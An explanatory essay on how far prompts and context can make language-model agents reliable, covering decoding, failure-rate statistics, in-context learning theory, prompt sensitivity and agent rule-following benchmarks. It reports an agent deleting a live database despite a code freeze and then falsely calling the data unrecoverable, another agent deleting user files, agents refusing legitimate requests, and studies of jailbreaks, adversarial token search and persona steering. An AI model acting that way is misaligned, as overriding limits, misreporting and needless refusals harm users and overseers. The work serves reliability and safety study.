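# What prompting and context design can guarantee about language model reliability

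## What a failure rate is and what a guarantee would mean

A language model takes in a passage of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is, and a separate procedure picks one. People who build products on these models steer them mostly by placing instructions, examples and documents ahead of the user's question, a practice called prompt engineering or context design. How far anyone can rely on the result is a separate question, and it is pressing when software acts on the model's output before a person has read it.

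In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a platform that turns plain-language descriptions into software. (An agent is a language model whose output a surrounding program carries out as commands.) Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and his directives included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent's replies then stated that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

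It is unclear which instruction Lemkin gave eleven times. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but The Register quotes his "eleven times" just after a passage on a database of 4,000 invented people, so he may have been repeating a different prohibition. When he asked the agent for its reasons, it answered that it had "panicked". That answer came from the same process as the deletion command and is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

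The instruction did not protect the database. It may have made destructive commands less frequent, but nobody counted the sessions in which the agent kept to a freeze, so the size of any reduction is unknown. No other safeguard prevented the deletion. Development work and live data shared a single database, the agent had direct access to it, and SaaStr says enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible" on the platform at the time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Making a deletion impossible is a different standard from making it unlikely, and understanding the difference requires knowing what happens between an instruction and a command.

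### From text to probabilities and back

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer converts input text into a sequence of tokens and converts the model's output tokens back into text, as Suzuki and Wang explain in *Probabilistic Language Models and Sampling*. The context is everything the model receives before it answers. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, followed by examples, retrieved documents, tool results and the earlier turns of the conversation. In Lemkin's case, the context included his freeze order and, according to SaaStr, the empty query results that came just before the deletion.

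From the context $c$ the model computes a score $s(w)$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* give it in the form that includes the temperature $T$, a setting that sharpens or flattens the result:

$$P_T(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

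If three candidate tokens score 6, 2 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. Halving the temperature changes these to 99.97%, 0.03% and 0.0006%, while doubling it gives roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. Neither a very low nor a very high temperature is ideal for prose. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) note in *Text Generation* that sharply peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text.

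Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into actual text. Plain sampling draws a token at random, each with its own probability. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest. In between, top-$k$ sampling draws only from the $k$ likeliest tokens, and nucleus sampling from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share such as 90%. The program appends the chosen token to the context and runs the model again, token after token, a loop that slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) set out in two steps: compute the probability of the next token given the text so far, then sample. The probability of a whole output $y$ is therefore a product,

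$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

and the probabilities of all possible outputs for one context form the output distribution. A command that deletes a database is one such output, or part of one.

Setting the temperature to zero, which by convention means greedy decoding, often doesn't remove chance from a model's output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services give varying answers even at that setting. The explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, is server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. This changes the last digits of the sums, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that in the Thinking Machines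 experiment, 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different completions, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. After the engineers made the order of the sums independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

That repair helps reproduce a fault, but it doesn't make the answer right, since a fully repeatable system can issue the same wrong command every time.

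### Counting failures

A failure is an output or action that breaks a requirement stated in advance. Failure is easy to define for Lemkin's freeze, because any change without permission counts, whether or not it does harm. Other requirements need more care. An assistant that refuses every question never gives a wrong answer, so a deployer who counts only wrong answers will rate it perfect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts abstaining or handing over to a person as reliable behaviour when the system's reasoning lacks support. That seems right, but it means that a deployer who also wants answers must state that as a second requirement and measure it separately.

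The failure rate is the probability of a failure per call or per task, over a stated population of inputs. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the system fails on input $x$, and $D(x)$ the share of that input in the population. Then

$$F = \sum_x D(x)\, p(x).$$

A failure rate depends on the population $D$ as well as on the model and prompt. People often leave $D$ out and quote a failure rate "of the model", but any such rate assumes a particular $D$. Suppose a customer-service assistant must not give out other people's addresses. It does so in 1 of every 100,000 conversations with routine questions, and in 1 of every 50 where the caller claims to be the customer's spouse. If callers claiming to be spouses make up 0.1% of the traffic, the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. If they make up 10%, the rate is about 2 in 1,000, some 67 times higher, with the same model and prompt.

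Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. They use incident reports as a guide to causes, but don't compute failure rates from them without a record of exposure, meaning how many tasks or tool calls the system handled. The Replit deletion, for example, is one failure among an unknown number of tasks. They add that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so anything affected by a change to the prompt, the model or a tool needs testing again.

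The formula also assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to make the model fail. Ordinary users misspell things, rephrase and change their minds, and the mix of inputs can drift, but they don't search for the inputs on which $p(x)$ is largest. An attacker does, and can also try again. The spouse story from the example works once in 50 attempts, so someone who repeats it in 100 independent conversations has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.98^{100}$). An average over ordinary traffic has almost no bearing on that figure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) accordingly leaves out adversarial attacks and measures only natural variation and incidental faults.

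Their work also shows that an average hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. For example, two agents might each succeed on 90% of runs over 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 90 tasks and never solves the other ten, while the second has a 90% chance of solving each task on any run. If every task is run five times, the first agent completes 90 of them on all five runs, and the second only about 59. The first agent's errors are systematic failures, which recur on most runs of the same input. Tests can find them, but retrying won't fix them. The second agent's errors are random failures, which a repeated run would usually not reproduce, so a single passed test is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

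Rabanser and colleagues measure this with a score for outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs on which the agent succeeded at that task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The two imaginary agents would score 1 and 0.64. The researchers tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times per task on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but used the providers' defaults for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and don't let users change the temperature. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and agents often failed on some runs of a task they had solved on others. Smaller models were often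 at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, are a narrow base, but the inconsistency appeared on both.

### Three things people mean by a guarantee

A shop might use an assistant to answer customers' questions about their orders, with the requirement "never disclose another customer's address". Before anyone can promise this, somebody has to define the specification, the exact statement used to check an output. That means deciding whether a postcode alone counts as an address, and whether "we left your parcel with the neighbour at number 12" discloses one. In this example, the shop decides that the rule covers only full street addresses belonging to anyone but the logged-in customer.

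A guarantee by construction means that no output the system can produce, for any input, breaks the specification, because a mechanism outside the model makes a violation impossible. The shop could build its order lookup to take the customer's identity from the login, never from anything the model writes, and to return only that customer's rows from the database. If no other customer's address enters the context, the assistant has none to pass on, regardless of sampling or what the user types. This holds only if the login is sound and no side channel, such as a driver's note in a retrieved document, brings in another customer's address. Even then, the model could make up an address that happens to belong to a real customer, and the lookup rule can't prevent that. The mechanism therefore guarantees only that no address passes from the database to the wrong customer, which is narrower than the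 requirement.

Replit's current documentation, *Production databases*, makes a claim of this kind when it states that "Agent is not able to modify the production database." Live data is now kept separate from the database in which the agent works, and the agent reads it through a read-only copy. The agent's output can still lead to lost data, however. When a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables and columns, carry over to the live one. The platform flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

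A statistical bound is a weaker guarantee. The shop states an upper limit on the failure rate, a confidence level, and the assumptions on which both depend. Suppose the shop draws 3,000 conversations at random from last quarter's traffic, has people check every reply, and finds no disclosure. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain no disclosures just under 5% of the time ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.0497$). The shop can then state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% describes the method, which would set the limit too low at most one time in twenty if used repeatedly. At 200,000 conversations a month, a rate just under the limit would still mean nearly 200 disclosures. The shop can't rely on this limit if next quarter's customers ask different things, the reviewers missed a disclosure, somebody edits the prompt, or an attacker starts choosing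 the inputs.

An empirical assurance is an expectation based on past tests. For example, before launch, staff might try a few hundred questions, including some meant to trick the assistant, and find no failures. This differs from a statistical bound because the staff didn't draw the questions at random from a stated population, so they can't calculate a limit on the failure rate from the results, however many questions they tried. The results are still evidence, and a few inventive testers may well find faults that a random sample would miss.

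InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) relays an account of how such an expectation can fail. A developer had told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The first ten tasks went well. The eleventh involved a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 of those files. The story rests on one person's post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses the word "allegedly". If the story is accurate, the ten good results were evidence about similar tasks, and the eleventh task was different.

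Suppose the shop's assistant gives one customer another customer's address. If the shop had a guarantee by construction, either a premise was false or the specification had a gap, and its engineers can look for the defect. If it had a statistical bound, nothing is necessarily wrong, because the bound allowed for some such failures, and only many more of them would show it to be false. If it had only a record of past tests, the failure refutes no claim, because nobody had stated a failure rate, but the staff now have less reason for confidence.

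## How a prompt changes the output distribution

A prompt does not change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores. Training fixed them, and every call uses the same ones. When Lemkin typed his freeze order, only the context $c$ in $P(y \mid c)$ changed. Statisticians call this conditioning. For example, rain is more likely when the barometer is falling than on a random day, though the climate is the same.

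That description is correct but explains little, since it fits any rule that turns text into probabilities. A useful theory has to predict how much a given piece of text will change the probability of a given output.

### Prompts as evidence about a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a language model uses its context as evidence about the kind of document it is continuing. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish", even though nobody explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples. Its training text did contain biographies, which tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word of a biography well, the model has to infer from the opening lines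 that the text is a biography.

Xie and colleagues call the hidden document type a latent concept, written $\theta$. In their account the model behaves as if it inferred $\theta$ from the context and then averaged its predictions over all the concepts, giving more weight to the more plausible ones:

$$p(y \mid c) = \int p(y \mid \theta, c)\, p(\theta \mid c)\, d\theta$$

The weight $p(\theta \mid c)$ is the concept's posterior probability given the context. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to $p(c \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, where $p(c \mid \theta)$ is how likely the context is under the concept and $p(\theta)$ is how common the concept was in training.

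Suppose a coding agent's context fits two concepts: "frozen project", under which the agent issues a destructive command in 0.1% of sessions, and "routine maintenance", under which it does so in 20%. If the context puts 95% of the weight on the frozen project, the failure rate is $0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 20\%$, or about 1.1%. A firmer instruction that raises the weight to 99% lowers the rate to about 0.3%. Even with all the weight on the frozen project, which is the right concept, the agent would still fail in 0.1% of sessions.

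Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the right concept wins, but their assumptions are much tidier than real text:

- Each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that steps between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The concept sets the probabilities of the steps.
- The language model reproduces the training distribution exactly.
- The prompt is a string of independent examples of equal length, all generated under one concept and separated by a delimiter such as a line break.
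- The delimiter is not much likelier under one concept than under another, and each example starts roughly as text after a delimiter would in training.
- The prompt's concept is among those in the training data, and under it every step between states and every token has a probability above zero.

They also need a condition called distinguishability. A prompt made of unrelated examples is odd text, since "German" rarely leads straight to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a biography, and these joins can count as evidence against the right concept. Each example therefore has to carry more evidence for the right concept $\theta^*$ than the joins can take away:

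$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \| \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the length of an example, $KL_j$ measures how much the two concepts' predictions for its $j$-th token differ, and the terms on the right bound the error from the joins. If the condition holds for every wrong concept, the weights of the wrong concepts shrink roughly exponentially as examples are added, and in the limit the model's most likely answer is the best one for the task. After any finite number of examples, the wrong concepts can still have some weight.

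To test this, the researchers trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, except when the training documents all came from one concept. The models also failed on prompts built from concepts that were not in the training data. In this setting, then, a model can use examples to select among patterns it learned in training, but can't learn new patterns from them. Other results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, whereas the proof treats the probability of the examples as roughly a product, which doesn't depend on order. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none.

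### Adding up evidence in log-odds

The theorem describes what happens with unlimited examples, but a deployer has a prompt of finite length and wants to know how much one more paragraph will do. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for this. They reduce the concepts to two, a target $\theta$ and everything else, $\theta'$, and work with log-odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. On this scale Bayes' rule is a sum:

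$$\log \frac{p(\theta \mid c)}{p(\theta' \mid c)} = \log \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta')} + \log \frac{p(c \mid \theta)}{p(c \mid \theta')}$$

The first term on the right is the starting point set by training, and the second is the evidence in the context. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts log-odds $z$ back into a probability.

Bigelow and colleagues model the evidence from a context of $N$ worked examples that all match the target concept. Earlier studies had found that extra examples improve a model's predictions along a power law, with later ones adding less. The researchers therefore multiply the total evidence, which would be proportional to $N$ if every example counted in full, by a discount factor $N^{-\alpha}$. The evidence then grows as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants to fit.

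The formula also covers activation steering, a technique that changes the numbers inside the model during a run and leaves the prompt alone. Researchers record the model's internal values on two contrasting sets of prompts, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple $m$ of the difference to the internal values in later runs. If the model represents a concept as a direction among those values, this adds a constant $a \cdot m$ to the log-odds whatever the context contains, much as a change in the starting point would. The full model is

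$$\log\text{-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the value with no steering and no examples. The probability of the target behaviour is the sigmoid of this sum. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off, and it passes one half at $N^* = \left[-(a m + b)/\gamma\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on personas that models normally reject, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They showed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, between 0 and 128 in-character answers, steered it at 33 different strengths, and asked whether given statements were something it would say. They fitted the four constants to average behaviour, then predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 across five personas, and predicted and measured crossover points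 $N^*$ had a correlation of 0.97. The formula fitted a 70-billion-parameter model equally well, though that model switched persona after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to show.

The effect of steering is linear only over a moderate range of strengths. At large strengths the answers drifted towards chance, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the same pattern with an extra factor that weakens the effect as the model's internal values leave their normal range. Two concepts are also too few for some purposes. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, steering a model towards sadness also changed its measured belief in anger.

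A more serious limit for reliability is that errors on rare events barely affect a correlation between probabilities. If the formula predicted 0.01% where the true probability was 0.1%, the predicted failure rate would be wrong by a factor of ten, but the correlation would hardly change. The evidence supports the formula where behaviour is changing visibly, so applying it to failures of 1 in 100,000 is an extrapolation.

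### From 10% to 1 in 100,000

To extrapolate, suppose an agent fails in 10% of runs, so its odds of failure are 1 to 9 and its log-odds are about −2.2. Adding an instruction that shifts the log-odds by −3, which divides the odds by about 20, lowers the log-odds to −5.2 and the failure rate to about 0.55%. A second shift of the same size lowers them to −8.2 and about 0.03%. Reaching a rate of 1 in 100,000, or log-odds of −11.5, takes a total shift of about −9.3, slightly more than three such instructions. No finite number of finite shifts can reach a rate of zero, because its log-odds are minus infinity. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a similar result for steering in a simplified model, where the intervention rescales the token probabilities after multiplying each by an exponential factor that can be tiny but never zero.

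The first instruction cut the failure rate by more than nine percentage points and the second by only about half a point, though both shifted the log-odds by the same amount. Someone who tested each version on 300 runs would see about 30 failures with no instruction, one or two with the first and most likely none with both, and could easily conclude that the second instruction did nothing. A user's message can also shift the log-odds the other way, and one that contributes +3 would cancel the second instruction and bring the rate back to 0.55%.

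The same prompt can shift log-odds by different amounts in different models, so treating the shifts as equal is a simplification. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models pairs of sentences to classify, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that directed attention to contradictions. The share of real contradictions that the models caught rose from 29% to 45% in SmolLM2, from 19% to 45% in Mistral-7B and from 81% to 97% in Qwen3-4B. In log-odds, the increases are about 0.7, 1.3 and 2.0. These figures are averages over many sentence pairs, so the shift on any one pair may be different again.

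One way to seek a second shift is to repeat the instruction. If copies of an instruction counted like the examples in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, doubling their number would multiply the total shift by $2^{1-\alpha}$, which is less than two whenever $\alpha$ is above zero. The table starts from the same 10% and compares equal shifts with shifts discounted at $\alpha = 0.5$, an illustrative value.

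| Copies of the instruction | Failure rate if each copy adds −3 | Failure rate if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 0.00007% | 0.03% |
| 10 | about 1 in 100 trillion | 0.0008% |

A failure rate of one in 100 trillion runs from pasting a sentence ten times is not credible. The right-hand column probably overstates the effect of repetition too, because each example in the experiments posed a new question and so added information, while the tenth copy of a sentence adds hardly any. Bigelow and colleagues didn't fit their curve to repeated instructions, so the true discount for those is unknown. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the eleven warnings that SaaStr reported would have had about 3.3 times the effect of one.

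There is another reason to expect worse results than the table shows. The formula assumes that a model that has settled on the right concept will always act on it. In the earlier example, the agent still issued a destructive command in 0.1% of sessions even with all the weight on the frozen project. If real models have a similar minimum failure rate, more evidence for the right concept can't reduce failures below it.

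### Which outputs a prompt can reach

The log-odds model describes the effect of a given text. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) instead ask whether any prompt would produce a given output. They borrow the question from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system through its inputs.

An output is reachable from a fixed text $x_0$ if placing some sequence of up to $k$ tokens in front of $x_0$ makes the model produce that output. The reachable set contains all such outputs. The experiments used greedy decoding and looked at a single output token, so "produce" here means that the token becomes the most likely one. The researchers searched for prompts with optimisation algorithms, which can return strings of tokens that make no sense to a reader.

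*What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting* tests how often adding at most ten tokens to a passage can make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. The tests used Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are small or early models by today's standards. On 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next. On 25 passages, it succeeded at least 85% of the time when the targets were the 75 tokens that the model already rated most likely. When targets were drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b was only 46%. All these percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

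Adding four or fewer tokens to the prompt made some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so a token near the bottom of the ranking has a probability below 1 in 60,000. Raising that to even 10% means increasing its log-odds by almost 9, about as large a shift as the deployer in the worked example needed in the other direction. A few well-chosen tokens can evidently change the output distribution more than the gradual effect of adding examples would suggest.

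Almost any reasonable answer seems reachable with some prompt, which is encouraging for prompt writers, but a deployer who wants to prevent a failure has a different problem. Reaching an output takes only one prompt that works, and under greedy decoding that prompt only has to make the desired token the most likely one. The token's probability could be 40%, in which case plain sampling would produce something else in most runs. To exclude an output, the deployer's system prompt has to keep that output's probability at zero, or below some tolerated limit, whatever users, documents and tools add to the context. These additions are also control inputs, so the larger the reachable set, the more outputs other people's text can cause.

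Bhargava and colleagues note that added tokens may still elicit an output that was initially improbable. Their experiments don't show how well a system prompt would prevent this, because they didn't include one. They also tested only single-token outputs, and a harmful command usually takes many tokens.

One proven limit on which outputs a prompt can produce applies to a single self-attention layer, the component of a model in which the representations of different tokens exchange information. If the layer's output without the added tokens points too far away from a desired output, no $k$ added tokens of limited size can correct it. The distance they can correct grows in proportion to $k$, so a longer prompt rules out fewer outputs. The theorem covers only the vectors inside one layer, while a real model stacks many layers with other components between them, so a deployer can't yet use the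 theorem to list texts that the model can't write.

### Same meaning, different effect

Neither account explains much about paraphrases. Real models often behave differently when a prompt is reworded, although *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) points out that with a perfect model of the world, logically equivalent phrasings would lead to identical behaviour. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of the alien organisms that models invent, and one model averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. But *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts about emergencies with careful paraphrases of them and detected no statistically reliable shift in any of four models.

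A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that a paraphrase is different evidence, because $p(c \mid \theta)$ depends on the exact words, and a request in legal English appears in different documents from the same request in slang. That is fair, but if any difference in wording may count as evidence for some concept, the theory is compatible with every possible result, and a deployer can't use it to predict which of two phrasings will fail less often. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving wording out of their formula. They use the number of examples instead, and they fitted the formula to averages over many randomly chosen contexts. The reachable set does account for wording, since it treats each string of tokens separately, but it describes what the best available string can do, not what an ordinary rephrasing will do.

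Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the cause inside the model. They treat it as a smooth function from an internal vector $h$, which represents the prompt, to the log-probability of the next token. For two prompts whose vectors differ by a small amount $\Delta h$, calculus gives an approximate limit on the difference in their effects:

$$|\Delta \log P(y)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log P(y)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

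The first factor on the right is the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in the vector. For rare outputs, a change in log-probability nearly equals the change in log-odds, so the right side limits how much the shifts from two phrasings can differ. If a model mapped prompts with the same meaning to nearly the same vector, the limit would be close to zero.

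Liu and Chu found the opposite in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In an image classifier they used for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, then synonyms. Within each model family, models with a higher limit also tended to score worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

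The explanation is plausible but not yet established. A high limit allows a large difference in output but doesn't require one, so it is consistent with paraphrases that change nothing. The approximation is reliable only when $\Delta h$ is small, but the main finding is that $\Delta h$ becomes large. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length one, which limits the distance between them to 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors and may partly reflect vectors that get longer from layer to layer. When Liu and Chu forced the two prompts' vectors to be equal at one layer, sensitivity fell. This supports a causal role for the distance, though some reduction was to be expected because the later layers then started from the same values.

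*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) conjectures a similar mechanism, in which equivalent questions are represented in different regions of the model's internal space and so activate different associations. It adds that models may have learned to rely on surface patterns in prompts. Either could explain why a model answers a question correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another, even though it learned the relevant fact in training.

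Kim and colleagues classify prompts by the direction in which they shift a model's answers. With a prompt that helped it catch more contradictions, Qwen3-4B recognised 78% of true entailments, where one sentence follows from the other, down from 87%. A prompt that stressed uncertainty made Mistral-7B better at spotting undecided pairs, but it then caught only 1% of the contradictions, down from 19%. An instruction against one kind of failure can therefore make another kind more frequent, and a deployer who tests only for the first will miss the increase. This classification works best for prompts that differ in emphasis. Kim and colleagues wrote one prompt for each condition and acknowledge that only families of paraphrases could separate the effect of a prompt's meaning from that of its wording.

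No explanation so far gives a dependable rule for wording a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested 50 prompts that instruct models to grade other models' answers, and sorted them by features such as length, verb choice, sentence structure and whether they assign the model a role. None of these features consistently raised agreement among the grading models. For now, the only way to learn how much a particular wording shifts the output distribution is to run the prompt and count the outputs.

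## How much prompts and context have changed measured failure rates

A company may let an agent make bank transfers but forbid any above $500. The model can't have learned that limit in training, so somebody has to write it into the context. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du et al., 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

### The same agent with and without the rules

The researchers worked in simulated software environments, each with a small database and a set of tools. They wrote rules from ten templates, including limits on amounts, bans on backdating and a requirement for two approvals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote requests for both forbidden and allowed actions, and an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 received them. In every forbidden request, the rules permitted the tool itself, and the call broke a rule only because of the amount, the record or the circumstances. The agent therefore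 couldn't comply just by avoiding banned tools.

Without the rules in its prompt, the agent executed a violating call in 98.5% of the 535 episodes built around a violation. With the rules, it did so in 14.77% (79 episodes). It also refused 47 of 535 legitimate requests (8.79%), up from none without the rules. In a smaller test in other environments, violations fell from 99.34% to 13.16% and refusals rose from 0 to 9.21%.

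The 98.5% rate doesn't show how often an uninstructed agent would break rules at work. Shang and colleagues built the test from calls that a Sonnet 5 agent had already made without seeing the rules, and they counted an episode as violating only if its call broke one, so a rate near 100% was almost certain. The 14.77% rate is more useful, but it applies to requests that another model wrote to induce violations.

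Ordinary traffic would give very different figures. If one request in 1,000 asked for something forbidden and the agent behaved as it did in the test, violations would occur in about 1 of every 6,800 requests. The agent would also refuse about 88 of the 999 legitimate requests in each thousand, so it would prevent less than one violation for every 88 legitimate requests it refused. It would probably refuse fewer in practice, because the legitimate requests in the test were also about actions that a rule covers, and much ordinary traffic would not involve such actions. The 14.77% violation rate is the relevant figure for a user who deliberately asks for forbidden actions.

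Shang and colleagues also tested a guard, a second model that checks each call the agent proposes against the rules and decides whether to block it. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, as the guard over ten rounds. In each round, Sonnet 4.6 wrote new requests, and the researchers retrained the guard on equal numbers of violating and compliant calls, including some it had just misclassified. The finished guard filtered the calls of the agent that hadn't been given the rules. Violations got through in 8.22% of the violating episodes, and the guard blocked at least one call in 7.48% of the legitimate ones.

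Before training, the same model with the same prompt let through 19.63% of the violating episodes and wrongly blocked 3.55% of the legitimate ones. Training more than halved the missed violations but doubled the false blocks. The wording of the guard's prompt also affected the error rates. Three prompt designs for the untrained guard let through 24.5%, 19.6% and 16.1% of the violating episodes. The design that let through 16.1% wrongly blocked 7.7% of the legitimate episodes, about twice as many as the design that let through 19.6%.

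On these figures the trained guard does better than the instructed agent on both measures, but a guard can only pass or block a call, while an instructed agent can look for a permitted way to do what the user wants. Shang and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks either system completed, and they didn't repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

### Six models under three system prompts

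A system prompt can give a model new information, such as a $500 limit. But any large model's training data already includes a great deal about many other requirements, such as medical confidentiality and password protection, so stating these in the prompt mostly adds a reminder. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested how much such reminders help, using six models in February 2026.

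Their agents worked in six fields, including finance, law and the running of computer systems, with tools that returned invented records containing personal data. Each field had seven scenarios that sought a forbidden tool call. Five used jailbreaks, which are texts meant to talk a model out of its restrictions, and two simply asked. The researchers ran every scenario with three system prompts:

- a neutral one, which described the agent's role and tools;
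- the same text plus a safety paragraph, which instructed the agent to verify before any call that the action was authorised, and to explain a refusal rather than proceed;
- the neutral text plus a paragraph urging the agent to call tools proactively and use all of them.

A run counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden call. The table gives the percentage of safe runs out of about 750 for each combination of model and prompt. The last column, calculated from the rounded percentages, shows how much the safety paragraph reduced the odds of a forbidden call compared with the neutral prompt.

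| Model | Neutral | Safety paragraph | Tool-use paragraph | Range in points | Odds of a forbidden call divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 | 4.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 | 5.0 |

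Cartagena and Teixeira conclude from the ranges that Claude's safe behaviour comes largely from its training, while much of GPT-5.2's depends on the prompt. If training alone determined a model's behaviour, changing the system prompt would have no effect, so a wide range means that the deployer's prompt has a large influence. Someone who edits the system prompt of a GPT-5.2 agent only to make the agent more thorough may therefore greatly increase the number of forbidden calls it makes.

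However, the two models differ less than the figures of 21 and 57 points suggest, because a model that is already safe in 80% of runs has only 20 points left to gain. The safety paragraph had a similar effect on both models, dividing the odds of a forbidden call by 4.8 for Claude and 6.0 for GPT-5.2. Going from the worst prompt to the best divided those odds by about 7 for Claude and 14 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 does seem more sensitive to the prompt, but Claude's range is narrow partly because its rate of safe runs was already high.

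It is also unclear whether Claude's training taught it to judge which calls are permitted or mainly to avoid tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude called no tool in 74% of runs, which automatically makes a run safe, while DeepSeek called none in 7%. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models were safe only 11–24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore attribute Claude's lead mainly to avoiding tools, not to better judgement. That may be too harsh, because declining outright is the right response to a request for forbidden data, and excluding runs without tool calls removes those successes. Settling the question would require knowing how often Claude also left its tools unused when the request was legitimate. The study's control runs with legitimate requests checked for forbidden calls. Claude made none in 648 runs, which is compatible with either explanation.

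DeepSeek's share of safe runs rose from 21% to 50% when the prompt included the paragraph urging it to use tools. With that paragraph, the model called tools less often, and the share of runs without any call rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira have no explanation for this. Nobody would have predicted it from reading the paragraph, and someone deploying a DeepSeek agent would have discovered it only by counting tool calls.

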